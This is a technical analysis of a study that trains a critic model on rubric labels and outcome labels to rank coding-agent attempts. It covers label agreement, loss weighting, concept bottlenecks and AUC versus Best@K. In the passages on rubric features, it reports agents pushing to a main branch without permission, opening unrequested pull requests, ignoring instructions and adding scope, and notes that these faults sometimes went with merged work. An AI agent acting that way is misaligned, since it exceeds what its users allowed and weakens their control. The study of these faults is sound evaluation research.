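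In real use, most effects are close to zero. Insufficient testing is the example that best explains why rubric supervision might work, but it changes the success rate by only one point. Reversion requests have the largest effect that passed the correction, but they followed only 193 segments and aren't available to the critic when it scores. Even frustrated users were about as likely as others to succeed in the end.

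Loops, file management errors, risky actions and scope creep were significantly associated with higher success, the opposite of what was expected. Only two agent faults, insufficient analysis and misunderstood intention, were significantly associated with lower success. Counting the small effects as well, eight of the thirteen agent faults went with slightly higher success. Wang and colleagues write that the faults "generally remain negatively associated with success" in real use, but this table does not support that. OpenHands tells its customers that the features predict real outcomes, and that which ones do so can differ between benchmarks and production. The second claim is right, but the first holds for only a few features, and some of those predict success where they should predict failure.

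Wang and colleagues also combined the three columns into one p-value per feature. The combined p-value for loops is below 0.001, even though loops are associated with more success in one column and less in the other two. It shows an association in at least one column but ignores the direction, so it can't confirm that a feature marks a fault.

The study analysed both merges and code survival, but the table does not specify which outcome its OpenHands column uses. The counts suggest merges, because the four follow-up features that normally exclude one another add up to 7,584 segments, more than the 5,349 that have a survival label. But in their discussion, Wang and colleagues link the effect of reversion requests to code survival.

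### Why some faults go with success

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to noisy outcomes and to the difficulty of crediting the right segment. They do not explain why some effects have the wrong sign, so the following explanations are conjecture.

If the column uses merges, an agent may leave a function unfinished in one segment and complete it in the next, and both segments count as successes. This would push effects towards zero, which fits incomplete implementation and insufficient debugging, but it would not by itself make the effects positive.

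Selection could make them positive, because the analysis includes only work that reached a pull request. A user who sees the agent repeat a failed command may give up, and that session never enters the data. The loops that remain come from users who thought the task worth continuing and who may have been more likely to get it merged.

The definition of risky actions may itself be responsible. The instructions give pushing code to a project's main branch without permission as an example, and list opening an unrequested pull request as a failure to follow instructions. An agent that does either breaks a rule but also moves its code closer to a merge. Extra files and features might also be merged if nobody reviews the change closely.

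The annotator, o3, could also be wrong. If it marks extra files as errors when users wanted them, the label partly records that the agent did more work. Testing this would require people to read a sample of the sessions.

Some of the results may also be less significant than reported. Fisher's test treats each segment as separate evidence, so ten segments from one merged pull request count as ten successes, and the test probably understates the uncertainty. Grouping the segments by pull request would show whether the effects of 4 to 6 points are still significant.

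Training on the labels could still be useful. A feature with little effect on its own may matter in combination with others, and learning to detect it may help the critic read the record better. But evidence of a benefit has to come from the critic's own results, because the features' associations with production outcomes do not establish one.

### How well the critic reproduces the labels

The critic can learn only labels that have some visible pattern. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the trained critic predicted o3's marks on held-out data. The AUC for each feature compares the segments o3 marked true with those it marked false.

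| Feature | AUC | Segments marked true |
|---|---|---|
| Loop behaviour | 0.94 | 105 |
| Agent-caused infrastructure issue | 0.91 | 16 |
| Insufficient clarification | 0.89 | 146 |
| Insufficient debugging | 0.88 | 470 |
| Incomplete implementation | 0.82 | 482 |
| Risky actions or permission | 0.82 | 157 |
| Insufficient testing | 0.81 | 859 |
| External infrastructure issue | 0.81 | 55 |
| Insufficient analysis | 0.79 | 489 |
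| Misunderstood intention | 0.76 | 270 |
| File management errors | 0.75 | 819 |
| Scope creep | 0.70 | 775 |
| Did not follow instruction | 0.70 | 1,423 |
| Improper tool use or setup | 0.66 | 330 |
| Other agent issue | 0.47 | 13 |

The mean is 0.78. Loops are easy to recognise because the same command and error repeat. To detect an ignored instruction, the critic has to find the instruction and compare it with everything the agent did. "Other agent issue" has no common pattern to learn, and with 13 examples its AUC is too uncertain to distinguish from guessing.

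Wang and colleagues describe 0.78 as the mean across all features, but the table lists only 15 of the 24. It omits all nine features that concern the user's reply, which are the hardest test of hindsight labels, so it doesn't show whether the critic can predict them.

The size of the test set is also unclear. Wang and colleagues give it as 1,547 segments from real use. But the table gives the 1,423 segments that did not follow an instruction as 40.1% of the total, which implies a total of about 3,550. The other rows imply the same total. One possible explanation is that the table also includes 2,000 SWE-bench trajectories, since each of the two agents in the study's tests produced that many.

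If so, some of the scores overstate how well the critic recognises the behaviours. In the outcome analysis, o3 marked insufficient clarification on only one SWE-bench trajectory. If the same trajectories are in this table, the other 145 cases come from real use. A critic that could tell benchmark tasks from real use, but had learned nothing about clarification, would then reach an AUC of about 0.79 on this feature. Separate results for real use and benchmarks would show whether the scores are inflated in this way.

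Whatever the mix, the table measures agreement with o3. Wang and colleagues say it does not measure correctness as people would judge it. If o3 wrongly marks every new file as an error, a critic that copies the mistake gets a high AUC.

*TraceML* (2026) studies how people and agents develop machine-learning programs, and uses a language model to label each change to the code. A small model trained on the labels for the size of a change matched that language model's labels on 92.8% of held-out cases. But a second large model agreed with them much less, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58.

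Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator assigned its usual number of marks at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The adjustment matters for rare features. If 3% of segments contain a loop, an annotator that always answers "false" is right 97% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

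### Checking the labels against people and other models

Wang and colleagues do not report comparing o3's labels with human ones. Studies of similar labels show that a model can label about as well as a person, or much worse.

In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6-sol labelled 17 kinds of error in 42 trajectories from reasoning tasks. The people agreed with each other moderately (kappa 0.47), and the model agreed with them about as well (0.54 on average). *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared labels from the open model GPT-OSS-120B with one person's on 56 steps of agents' work. Kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.11 for grounding, and the model marked planning on 22 steps while the person marked it on 11. The sample is small and the model isn't o3, but the result shows that plausible labels can differ widely from a person's.

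Agreement also varies between labels. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers labelled 185 records of agents operating desktop software. They agreed most on loops, with a kappa of 0.79, and least on "other" failures, with 0.47. Loops were also the easiest feature for the critic and "other" failures the hardest, so part of its difficulty may come from vague definitions. GPT-5.6-sol labelled the same records and marked ineffective recovery from a failure on about 78 of them, compared with 52 and 34 for the researchers. A critic trained on such labels would learn to raise too many warnings, and comparing it only with GPT-5.6-sol's labels would not reveal the problem.

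A team using a rubric could therefore have two people label a sample independently, without seeing the model's marks, and report kappa for each feature. A random sample would contain too few cases of the rare features. The agent caused an infrastructure problem in about 0.5% of segments in the critic's test, so 200 random segments would contain about one case. The team would need to add segments that o3 marked true for each rare feature, and some it marked false, to find both false alarms and misses.

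Human labels can also help tune the model's instructions before the full run. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) developed its list of 16 failure types much as Wang and colleagues did theirs, with models proposing patterns and people merging them. It then adjusted the model's instructions to match hand-labelled examples. For one failure type, running out of time, kappa was 0.48 with the original short definition. When a longer definition told the model to put this failure first, the model never chose it, so kappa fell to 0.

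People could instead check every label, as in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people reviewed each record and made the final decisions. Their agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 (kappa), though working from the same draft may have raised it. Checking 151,837 segments this way would be far too expensive.

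Checking the labels with a second model is cheaper. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same failures in six sets of tasks. Their agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 and was lowest in two sets with complex lists of failures. Human experts settled the disagreements. A team could do the same with a sample of OpenHands segments, and rewrite or drop features on which two capable models often disagree. Agreement would not prove the labels right, because both models could make the same mistake.

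The annotator may also treat some agents more leniently than others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. If some OpenHands users ran their agent on o3 or a related model, o3 might have overlooked faults in those sessions, and the critic would have learned to do the same.

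The team could check for this by measuring o3's errors against human labels separately for each agent backbone. *TraceML* includes a similar check, in which human reviewers agreed with the model's labels on 80% of changes made by people, 85% of those made by the Codex agent and 75% of those made by another agent, MLEvolve. These differences could be due to chance, because the samples had only 40, 40 and 20 changes. Even with 40 changes per group, each figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so ruling out a bias of five points would take several hundred segments from each agent.

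## Training one critic on rubric labels and outcome labels together

Developers can train one model on both rubric and outcome labels when every segment has a rubric label and a few also have an outcome label. Wang and colleagues start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and add an output layer that returns one score per label. According to the OpenHands model card, training adjusted all of the model's parameters, not just the new layer. The card lists 25 rubric outputs and the paper lists 24 features, but neither explains how the outputs represent the user's sentiment, the only feature with three possible values.

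In the usual design for such a classifier, the model's layers turn the text of a segment, $x$, into a list of numbers, $h(x)$. Each output is a weighted sum of those numbers, converted to a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(a \cdot h(x) + b), \qquad q_j = \sigma(a_j \cdot h(x) + b_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of success and $q_j$ is the predicted probability of rubric feature $j$. Each output has its own weights, but all use the same $h(x)$, so a rubric label can affect the success score only by changing the shared layers that produce $h(x)$.

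During training the critic accepts at most 64,000 tokens, and longer segments lose their oldest text. Segments from real use average 38,000 tokens, but one in ten has more than 69,000, so over a tenth lose their beginning, which contains the user's request. If the annotator had the full record, it could mark "did not follow instruction" because of a sentence missing from the critic's input, and the critic would have to predict the label without the evidence for it. The released model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, so in use it may score segments longer than any it had in training.

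### The joint loss

Training reduces a penalty, called the loss. For a yes-or-no label $t$ and a predicted probability $p$, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

$$H(t, p) = -t \ln p - (1-t)\ln(1-p).$$

Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard loss for a model with one main task and several auxiliary ones, which is the main loss plus a weighted sum of the others. Reward models that learn from attribute scores as well as preferences can use a similar sum. A critic also needs masks, because many of its labels are missing. For segment $i$, the loss is then

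$$\ell_i = m_i\,H(y_i, p_i) + \sum_j \lambda_j\, m_{ij}\, H(r_{ij}, q_{ij}).$$

For segment $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome label and $r_{ij}$ is the label for rubric feature $j$. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 otherwise, and $m_{ij}$ works the same way for each rubric label. The weight $\lambda_j$ sets how much feature $j$ counts relative to the outcome.

Suppose segment A is the first attempt at the word counter. Its survival is 0.6, which BCE-floor counts as a failure, and the user replied by asking the agent to undo some of the work. Segment B is an experiment that its user abandoned without replying, so it has no outcome label and no reply labels. The example uses only two rubric features, each with a weight of 0.5.

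| Output | A: label | A: prediction | A: penalty | B: label | B: prediction | B: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 0.7 | 1.20 | none | 0.7 | 0 |
| Insufficient testing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Reversion request | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | none | 0.2 | 0 |

The loss is 1.20 + 0.5 × (0.22 + 1.61) ≈ 2.12 for segment A and 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 for segment B. In an outcome-only critic, segment B would have zero loss and would not change the model's weights. Here, training on segment B raises the prediction for insufficient testing and changes the shared layers.

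The masks are essential because recording missing outcomes as 0 would train the critic on 146,024 false failures alongside 4,266 real survival labels. Recording missing replies as "false" would similarly teach the critic that users who say nothing have no complaints.

Wang and colleagues describe joint training in words, but their paper doesn't give a formula for the loss or the weights in it. The published code doesn't supply them either. The guide to the repository from OpenHands covers only annotation, and an earlier version's list of required software includes no library for training neural networks. According to the model card, training used binary cross-entropy on 26 labels, which is consistent with equal weights for all the outputs but also with other weights.

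### Far more rubric labels than outcome labels

Each of the 150,290 training segments from real use has at least 15 rubric labels, one for each of the thirteen agent features and two technical features. That makes about 2.25 million rubric labels, or 528 for every survival label. Adding the 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories raises the number of outcome labels to 8,504 and lowers the ratio of rubric labels to outcome labels to about 270.

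The last saved copy of the critic comes from training step 9,658. The training data has 154,528 records, exactly 16 times that number, so the critic probably went through the data once in batches of 16. If the order was random, an average batch had at least 240 rubric labels and 0.9 outcome labels, about 40% of batches had no outcome label, and 64% had none from real use.

With so few outcome labels, the way a developer averages the loss matters as much as the weights. If every label counts equally, outcomes make up less than 0.4% of the labels in the loss, which could leave the success output poorly trained. The developer could instead average the outcome penalties and the rubric penalties separately, then add the two averages. Both types of label then get equal total weight, so one outcome label counts as much as 270 rubric labels and training depends heavily on a few noisy outcome labels.

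Developers can try several weights and keep the one whose critic best predicts held-out outcomes. The best weight can vary a lot between tasks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a similar search when training models to predict both human-defined features of an image and its category. They chose a weight of 1 for grading knee x-rays and 0.01 for identifying birds.

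Goldfeder and colleagues also review methods that set the weights automatically. One, GradNorm, evens out how strongly each task changes the model. Another gives less weight to tasks with more uncertain labels, by learning a noise level $\sigma$ for each task and using the loss

$$\frac{L}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma.$$

For a task with average loss $L$, the best noise level is $\sigma^2 = L$, so the task's weight becomes $1/(2L)$. This could cause trouble with rare features, because their average loss is small even when the critic has learned nothing about them. In Wang and colleagues' test, the agent caused an infrastructure problem in 0.5% of segments, so a critic that always predicted 0.5% would have an average loss of only 0.03. For "did not follow instruction", which o3 marked on 40% of segments, a critic that always predicted 40% would have an average loss of 0.67. The automatic method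 would therefore give the rare feature about 21 times the weight of the common one, regardless of how good its labels were.

With equal weights, learning the rare feature does little to reduce the critic's training loss. A common remedy is to give each "true" label more weight. To balance a feature with a rate of 0.5%, each "true" would have to count 199 times as much as each "false", including any "true" labels that are wrong. The critic's output would also stop being a realistic probability, which matters if software sends the agent back to work whenever the predicted probability of a problem exceeds 75%.

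Developers also have to decide when to stop training. Performance on held-out outcome labels is a better guide than the total loss, which consists mostly of rubric penalties and can keep falling while the success score gets worse. Wang and colleagues tested five checkpoints of their critic on SWE-bench. Best@8 was highest at step 6,000 and 0.6 points lower at the end. That difference is about three tasks in 500, too small to show that the extra training did harm. The researchers report results from the final checkpoint, which avoids choosing one by its test score.

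### How rubric labels could improve the success score

Training on both kinds of label may help because all the records then train the shared layers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct can read code and conversation, but its original training did not teach it to condense 38,000 tokens of an agent's work into a few numbers that predict success. A few thousand outcome labels provide little training for this, and the rubric labels provide much more. Some of this benefit might come from any extra task that requires reading the record, such as the text prediction that improved Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics verifier. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a task, which would show how much the rubric's content adds.

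The content of the rubric labels could matter because the critic can learn from it which patterns to look for. Rich Caruana developed this idea in the 1990s in work on multi-task learning, which trains one model on several related tasks. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* calls one of its mechanisms "eavesdropping". Suppose two tasks depend on the same feature, but one uses it in a simple way and the other in a complicated way. A model trained only on the complicated task may never find the feature. If it also trains on the simple task, it learns the feature there and can then use it for the complicated one. In the simplest case, the simple task is to predict the feature itself. Rubric labels work this way, since the critic can learn to recognise testing from 150,290 direct labels instead of inferring its importance from 4,266 survival labels.

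Goldfeder and colleagues' experiments with small images show how large the benefit can be. A model trained only to sort images into 20 broad classes was right 71.9% of the time. When it also learned the 100 narrower classes, with equal weight, its accuracy on the broad classes rose to 75.5%. But this is an easier case than rubric supervision, because the narrow class determines the broad one, whereas an agent that skipped its tests may still have succeeded.

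The critic can also gain from the judgement of the annotator, o3, which is a more capable model and often has the user's reply as well. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) studied learning from "privileged information", which the learner has only during training. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides based on that work, gives the example of using a patient's current symptoms to predict the result of a treatment after a year. The privileged information is how the symptoms develop over the first three months. Hindsight labels have the same role for a critic. The released critic does predict what users will do next, since OpenHands lists "likely user follow-up patterns" among the results it displays.

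According to Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, privileged information can speed up learning by correcting the learner's measure of which examples are similar. For example, two segments may differ in programming language, length and topic, but both end with the user asking the agent to undo its work. Training on labels for that reply encourages the critic to learn what the segments have in common. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that learning can be much faster, but only if the extra information meets certain conditions.

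The extra information can also be harder to predict than the outcome. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the example of biopsy images with written medical reports, where predicting the report is probably harder than deciding whether the image shows cancer. It proposes distillation instead, in which a teacher model learns to predict the outcome from the extra information, and a student model learns from both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. Rubric supervision avoids part of the difficulty because the critic predicts a few marks rather than the user's whole reply. But o3 gives only yes-or-no marks, with "false" for doubtful cases, so the critic never learns which cases were close. Unlike the distillation teacher, o3 also did not learn from the outcomes, so its marks are judgements about behaviour rather than success.

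### A toy case with a misleading marker

Rubric labels could also stop the critic from relying on the wrong clue. Suppose success depends only on whether the agent ran tests. Let $t$ be +1 if it did and −1 if it did not. Let $s$ be +1 if the record contains a stylistic marker, here a closing summary with headings, and −1 if it does not. The records with outcome labels all come from one agent, which writes the summary whenever it has run tests and never otherwise, so $s$ always equals $t$. A second agent writes the summary whenever it has skipped tests and never otherwise.

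Let the critic's score be $\alpha t + \beta s$, with a target of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the labelled records perfectly, so those records can't be used to determine that only testing matters. Training that starts with both weights at zero increases them equally, so the outcome-only critic ends up with $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$.

We now add a rubric label for testing to records from both agents. If the shared layer is so narrow that it can pass on only one number, that number must be $t$, because the rubric output has to predict testing for both agents. The success output then cannot use the marker $s$. If the layer is wide enough to pass on both numbers, the rubric output uses only $t$. But the success output still receives both, and its labels still come only from the first agent, so it splits its weight between them as before.

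| Record | $t$ | $s$ | Outcome-only score | Score with rubric, narrow layer | Score with rubric, wide layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, success | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| First agent, failure | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second agent, success | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Second agent, failure | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The outcome-only critic gives every attempt by the second agent the same score, so it does no better than guessing. It can do worse than guessing if the marker is easier to detect than the testing. For example, if the marker's signal is twice as strong, the same training gives a score of $0.2t + 0.8s$, so the second agent's successes score −0.6 and its failures score +0.6.

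With a wide layer, training on the rubric can still help if it strengthens the signal for testing. If that signal becomes three times as strong as the marker's, the score is $0.9t + 0.1s$, and the second agent's successes score +0.8. Wang and colleagues' critic is closer to the wide case, because Qwen3-4B condenses a record into 2,560 numbers, far more than the 24 features. Rubric labels could therefore make the critic more robust, but the design does not guarantee it.

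### Auxiliary labels under distribution shift

Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, prove a general version of the narrow case. In their setting, a small set of numbers $w$ summarises everything in the input $x$ that matters for the target $y$ and for the auxiliary labels $z$:

$$w = Bx, \qquad y = \theta_w^\top w + \theta_u^\top u + \epsilon, \qquad z = Aw + Cu.$$

Here $u$ stands for influences that the input does not reveal, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the other symbols are fixed weights. The model first learns to predict $z$ through a layer as narrow as $w$, using unlabelled data, and then learns to predict $y$ from that layer. Xie and colleagues show that its expected error on new data is never higher than that of a model trained on $x$ and $y$ alone, however the mix of inputs changes:

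$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{new}}(\text{auxiliary})] \le \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{new}}(\text{baseline})].$$

The narrow layer leaves fewer weights to estimate from the scarce labels. When training and test data come from the same distribution, the avoidable error of linear regression is $d\sigma^2/n$, for $d$ inputs, $n$ labels and noise variance $\sigma^2$. With 4,266 labels, it would be $0.6\sigma^2$ for 2,560 inputs and about $0.006\sigma^2$ for 24.

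The proof assumes linear models, unlimited unlabelled data, at least as many auxiliary labels as there are numbers in $w$, and a relation between the input and the target that stays the same. A critic violates several of these conditions, and Wang and colleagues train on both kinds of label together instead of in two stages. Xie and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice because they used ordinary neural networks. They compared a baseline model with one that first learned to predict auxiliary labels. The table shows accuracy in percent on data like the training set and on shifted data.

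| Task | Auxiliary labels | Shift | Similar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in celebrity photos | Attributes such as beard or make-up | People wearing hats | 90.5 → 94.0 | 72.6 → 77.7 |
| Cropland in satellite images | Vegetation data and location | Other US states | 94.5 → 95.1 | 90.3 → 91.6 |
| Type of land cover | Climate data | Africa | 75.9 → 72.5 | 58.3 → 61.0 |

Accuracy on shifted data rose in all three tasks, although the uncertainty ranges overlap for land cover. On data similar to the training data, accuracy on land cover fell by more than three points. Rubric labels could likewise make a critic better on unfamiliar agents and worse on familiar ones.

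The source of the unlabelled data also mattered. In a smaller experiment on land cover, learning the climate data only from places outside Africa gave 57.7% accuracy in Africa, no better than the baseline. Including African data raised accuracy to 59.8%. In the toy case, rubric labels that covered only the first agent would also not help, because testing and the marker would still occur together. Developers who want a critic to work on a new agent should therefore annotate some of that agent's records, which they can do before any outcomes are available.

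Xie and colleagues also tried giving the auxiliary information to the model as an input, but accuracy on shifted cropland data fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. Such a model was still useful as a teacher. It predicted the missing targets for unlabelled data similar to the training set, and a second model learned from these predictions without needing the extra input. This raised land cover accuracy to 77.4% on similar data and 61.5% on shifted data, which removed the loss that auxiliary labels had caused. A critic developer could try the same by training a teacher that takes the rubric labels as input, including those for the user's reply, and using it to estimate outcomes for the 146,024 segments without a survival label. Wang and colleagues use those segments only for rubric prediction.

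### How rubric labels could make the critic worse

Rubric labels and outcome labels may require different changes to the same shared parameter. Suppose the outcome loss pushes a parameter up with strength 1, while each of 15 rubric features pushes it down with strength 0.1. With equal weights, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training moves the parameter in the wrong direction for predicting success. With a weight of 0.5 on each feature, the total is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and the conflict only slows learning. Conflicts that are weak individually can therefore matter when there are many features. One method in Goldfeder and colleagues' review weights each training example by how well its effect on the model agrees with what would improve the main task. That would be difficult here because it requires a reliable set of outcome labels for comparison.

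Features unrelated to success can also take up space in the shared layers. This is a serious problem for a narrow layer, which may have to drop something useful, but less of one for a layer with 2,560 numbers. A narrow layer removes misleading clues more reliably, but a poorly chosen rubric does it more harm. Most rubric features predicted success only weakly in real use, so a layer narrow enough to exclude everything except the rubric features would probably discard too much.

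A feature that correlates with success is not harmful in itself, even if developers expected it to correlate with failure. The critic learns to recognise the behaviour from the rubric labels, and it learns from the outcome labels whether the behaviour should raise or lower the success score. If loops correlate with merged work, the success output can give them a positive weight. But about half of the outcome labels come from SWE-Gym, where loops correlate with failure. The critic then has to learn that loops predict different outcomes in the two settings, or it will give them a compromise weight that fits neither well.

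The critic also learns the annotator's errors. Random errors do limited damage. If o3 missed 30% of untested work at random, the critic's probabilities would be too low, but with enough data it could still rank segments correctly. Systematic errors are worse, and more data does not remove them. Suppose the annotator in the toy case treats the closing summary as proof of testing. The rubric label then tracks $s$ instead of $t$, and the narrow layer passes on only the marker. The second agent's failures would score +1 and its successes −1, which is worse than using no rubric. The same problem occurs in image research. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) notes that labels made by models can be unreliable and may not capture what an individual image shows.

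### Concept bottlenecks

A stricter design makes the success score depend only on the predicted features. Koh and colleagues call this a concept bottleneck model. It first predicts a set of human-defined concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and then predicts the target from those concepts alone:

$$x \to \hat{c} \to \hat{y}.$$

In a multi-task model, by contrast, the concepts and the target are separate outputs of the shared layers. Wang and colleagues' critic is a multi-task model. If it gives 52% for success and 82% for insufficient testing, the 52% isn't calculated from the 82%. A user who knows that the agent did test its work therefore can't correct the 82% to get a new success score, as they could with a bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts in a bottleneck model reduced its error in grading x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

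They compared both designs with a standard model trained only on the target. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, both steps trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, steps trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck worked well for x-rays, where doctors use the same concepts to assign the grade, but it did worse on birds. On x-rays, one version matched the standard model with a quarter of the training data. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, points out that a bottleneck may lose information that the concepts don't cover. The rubric has many such gaps. An agent can read the code, follow every instruction, run the tests and still introduce a bug that none of the 24 features records.

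The bottleneck's clearest advantage was on images with misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues placed each bird species against one kind of scenery in training and changed the scenery in the test. The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. Koh and colleagues did not report results for a multi-task model on this test, so the result does not show that rubric labels would protect a critic like the one in Wang and colleagues' work.

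The benefit also depends on the quality of the concept labels. For a simple linear case in which the concepts fully determine the target apart from noise, Koh and colleagues derive a limit on the bottleneck's avoidable error, relative to a standard model's, when training data are plentiful:

$$\frac{\text{bottleneck}}{\text{standard}} \le \frac{k/d + \rho}{1 + \rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the noise variance of the concepts divided by that of the target. With $k = 24$ concepts and $d = 2{,}560$ inputs, the limit is about 0.1 when $\rho = 0.1$, 0.5 when $\rho = 1$, and 0.8 when $\rho = 4$. A bottleneck critic would therefore need rubric labels that are much less noisy than the outcomes.

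Even a bottleneck does not guarantee that the score reflects the named behaviours. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage, in which the concept scores carry extra information that the final step learns to use. A critic might score one agent's records 0.31 for insufficient testing and another's 0.34, and the final step could use the difference to identify the agent. Proposed remedies include training the two steps separately and rounding each concept score to yes or no. With rounding, though, any two attempts with the same 24 marks would get the same score, so the critic could not choose between them.

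## Testing whether rubric labels improve the ranking of attempts

If training on rubric labels helps a critic recognise success, that critic should choose better attempts than one trained on outcomes alone. Wang and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified and on held-out work from OpenHands users. They report both AUC and Best@K, which often give conflicting results. AUC mostly compares attempts at different tasks, while Best@K depends only on the choice between attempts at the same task.

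### Why a good AUC can hide bad choices

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one, and the critic scores them as follows:

| Task | Successes | Failures | Critic's choice | Random choice succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, all scored 0.90 | 1, scored 0.95 | Failure | 90% |
| Hard | 1, scored 0.10 | 9, all scored 0.20 | Failure | 10% |

Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. The nine successes on the easy task score above the nine failures on the hard one, so 81 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.81. But within each task, the critic scores the failures above the successes, so its top-scored attempt fails on both tasks. Choosing at random would succeed half the time on average.

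Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUC into these two parts:

$$\text{AUC} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the AUC within tasks is 0 and the AUC between tasks is 81/82, or about 0.99. A score that depended only on the task's difficulty would tie all attempts at the same task, so its AUC within tasks would be 0.5.

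Bulut tested published claims that a language model's internal state reveals very early whether its answer will be correct. A close reconstruction of one such result had an AUC of 0.849 after four tokens when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496, no better than guessing, among attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a score based on each problem's difficulty reached an AUC of 0.873 without using the reasoning.

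Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well an LLM judge's scores identify the best of several answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Part of the problem was that GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the comparisons within a prompt.

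Landesberg's test on 512 mathematics problems is a closer parallel to coding, where attempts either pass or fail. Each problem had 32 answers, marked right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. This gap was smaller because most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem. Selection still achieved only 30% of the possible improvement.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's certainty about each next token was better at identifying questions the model usually answers correctly than at telling correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question. This held for all five models they tested. They used certainty early in an answer to decide how many more answers to generate. A developer could similarly use a critic's score to decide which tasks need more attempts or a human reviewer.

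On SWE-bench, the AUC barely measures how well a critic ranks attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues had eight attempts at each of 148 mixed-outcome tasks. Each task has at most 16 success–failure pairs (when four attempts succeed and four fail), so there are at most 2,368 such pairs within tasks. There are about 342,000 success–failure pairs across all 1,184 attempts, so $\lambda$ is below 0.7%. The AUCs of two critics could therefore differ by less than 0.01 even if one ordered every within-task pair correctly and the other ordered every one wrongly.

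### The main comparison

The SWE-bench attempts came from two versions of the OpenHands agent, one running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.5. Each version made four attempts at each of the 500 tasks. The table gives Best@K on the 148 mixed-outcome tasks, with each critic's AUC on SWE-bench and on real use.

| Critic | AUC, real use | AUC, SWE-bench | Best@2 | Best@4 | Best@8 |
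|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge labels, outcome-only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 58.5% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.64 | 66.8% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Survival labels, outcome-only | 0.65 | 0.62 | 65.3% | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-floor | 0.69 | 0.62 | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-round | 0.54 | 0.66 | 66.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Survival labels and rubrics, MSE | 0.51 | 0.62 | 53.6% | 47.5% | 45.6% |
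| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.9% |

With survival labels, adding rubrics raised Best@8 from 63.6% to 73.8%, or by about 15 tasks. With merge labels, adding rubrics raised Best@8 from 57.1%, which was slightly worse than random choice, to 72.1%, or by about 22 tasks. The SWE-bench AUC stayed the same in both comparisons. The MSE critic shows the problem from the toy example in real data. It has the same AUC as the BCE-floor critic, but its choices are 12 points worse than random.

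The SWE-bench AUCs may not come from the same set of attempts as the Best@8 results. The critics appear to have predicted success for nearly every attempt, so their accuracy should be close to the overall success rate. Accuracy was about 69% for most of the critics, which matches neither the 57.9% success rate on the mixed-outcome tasks nor the 73.2% success rate on all 500 tasks.

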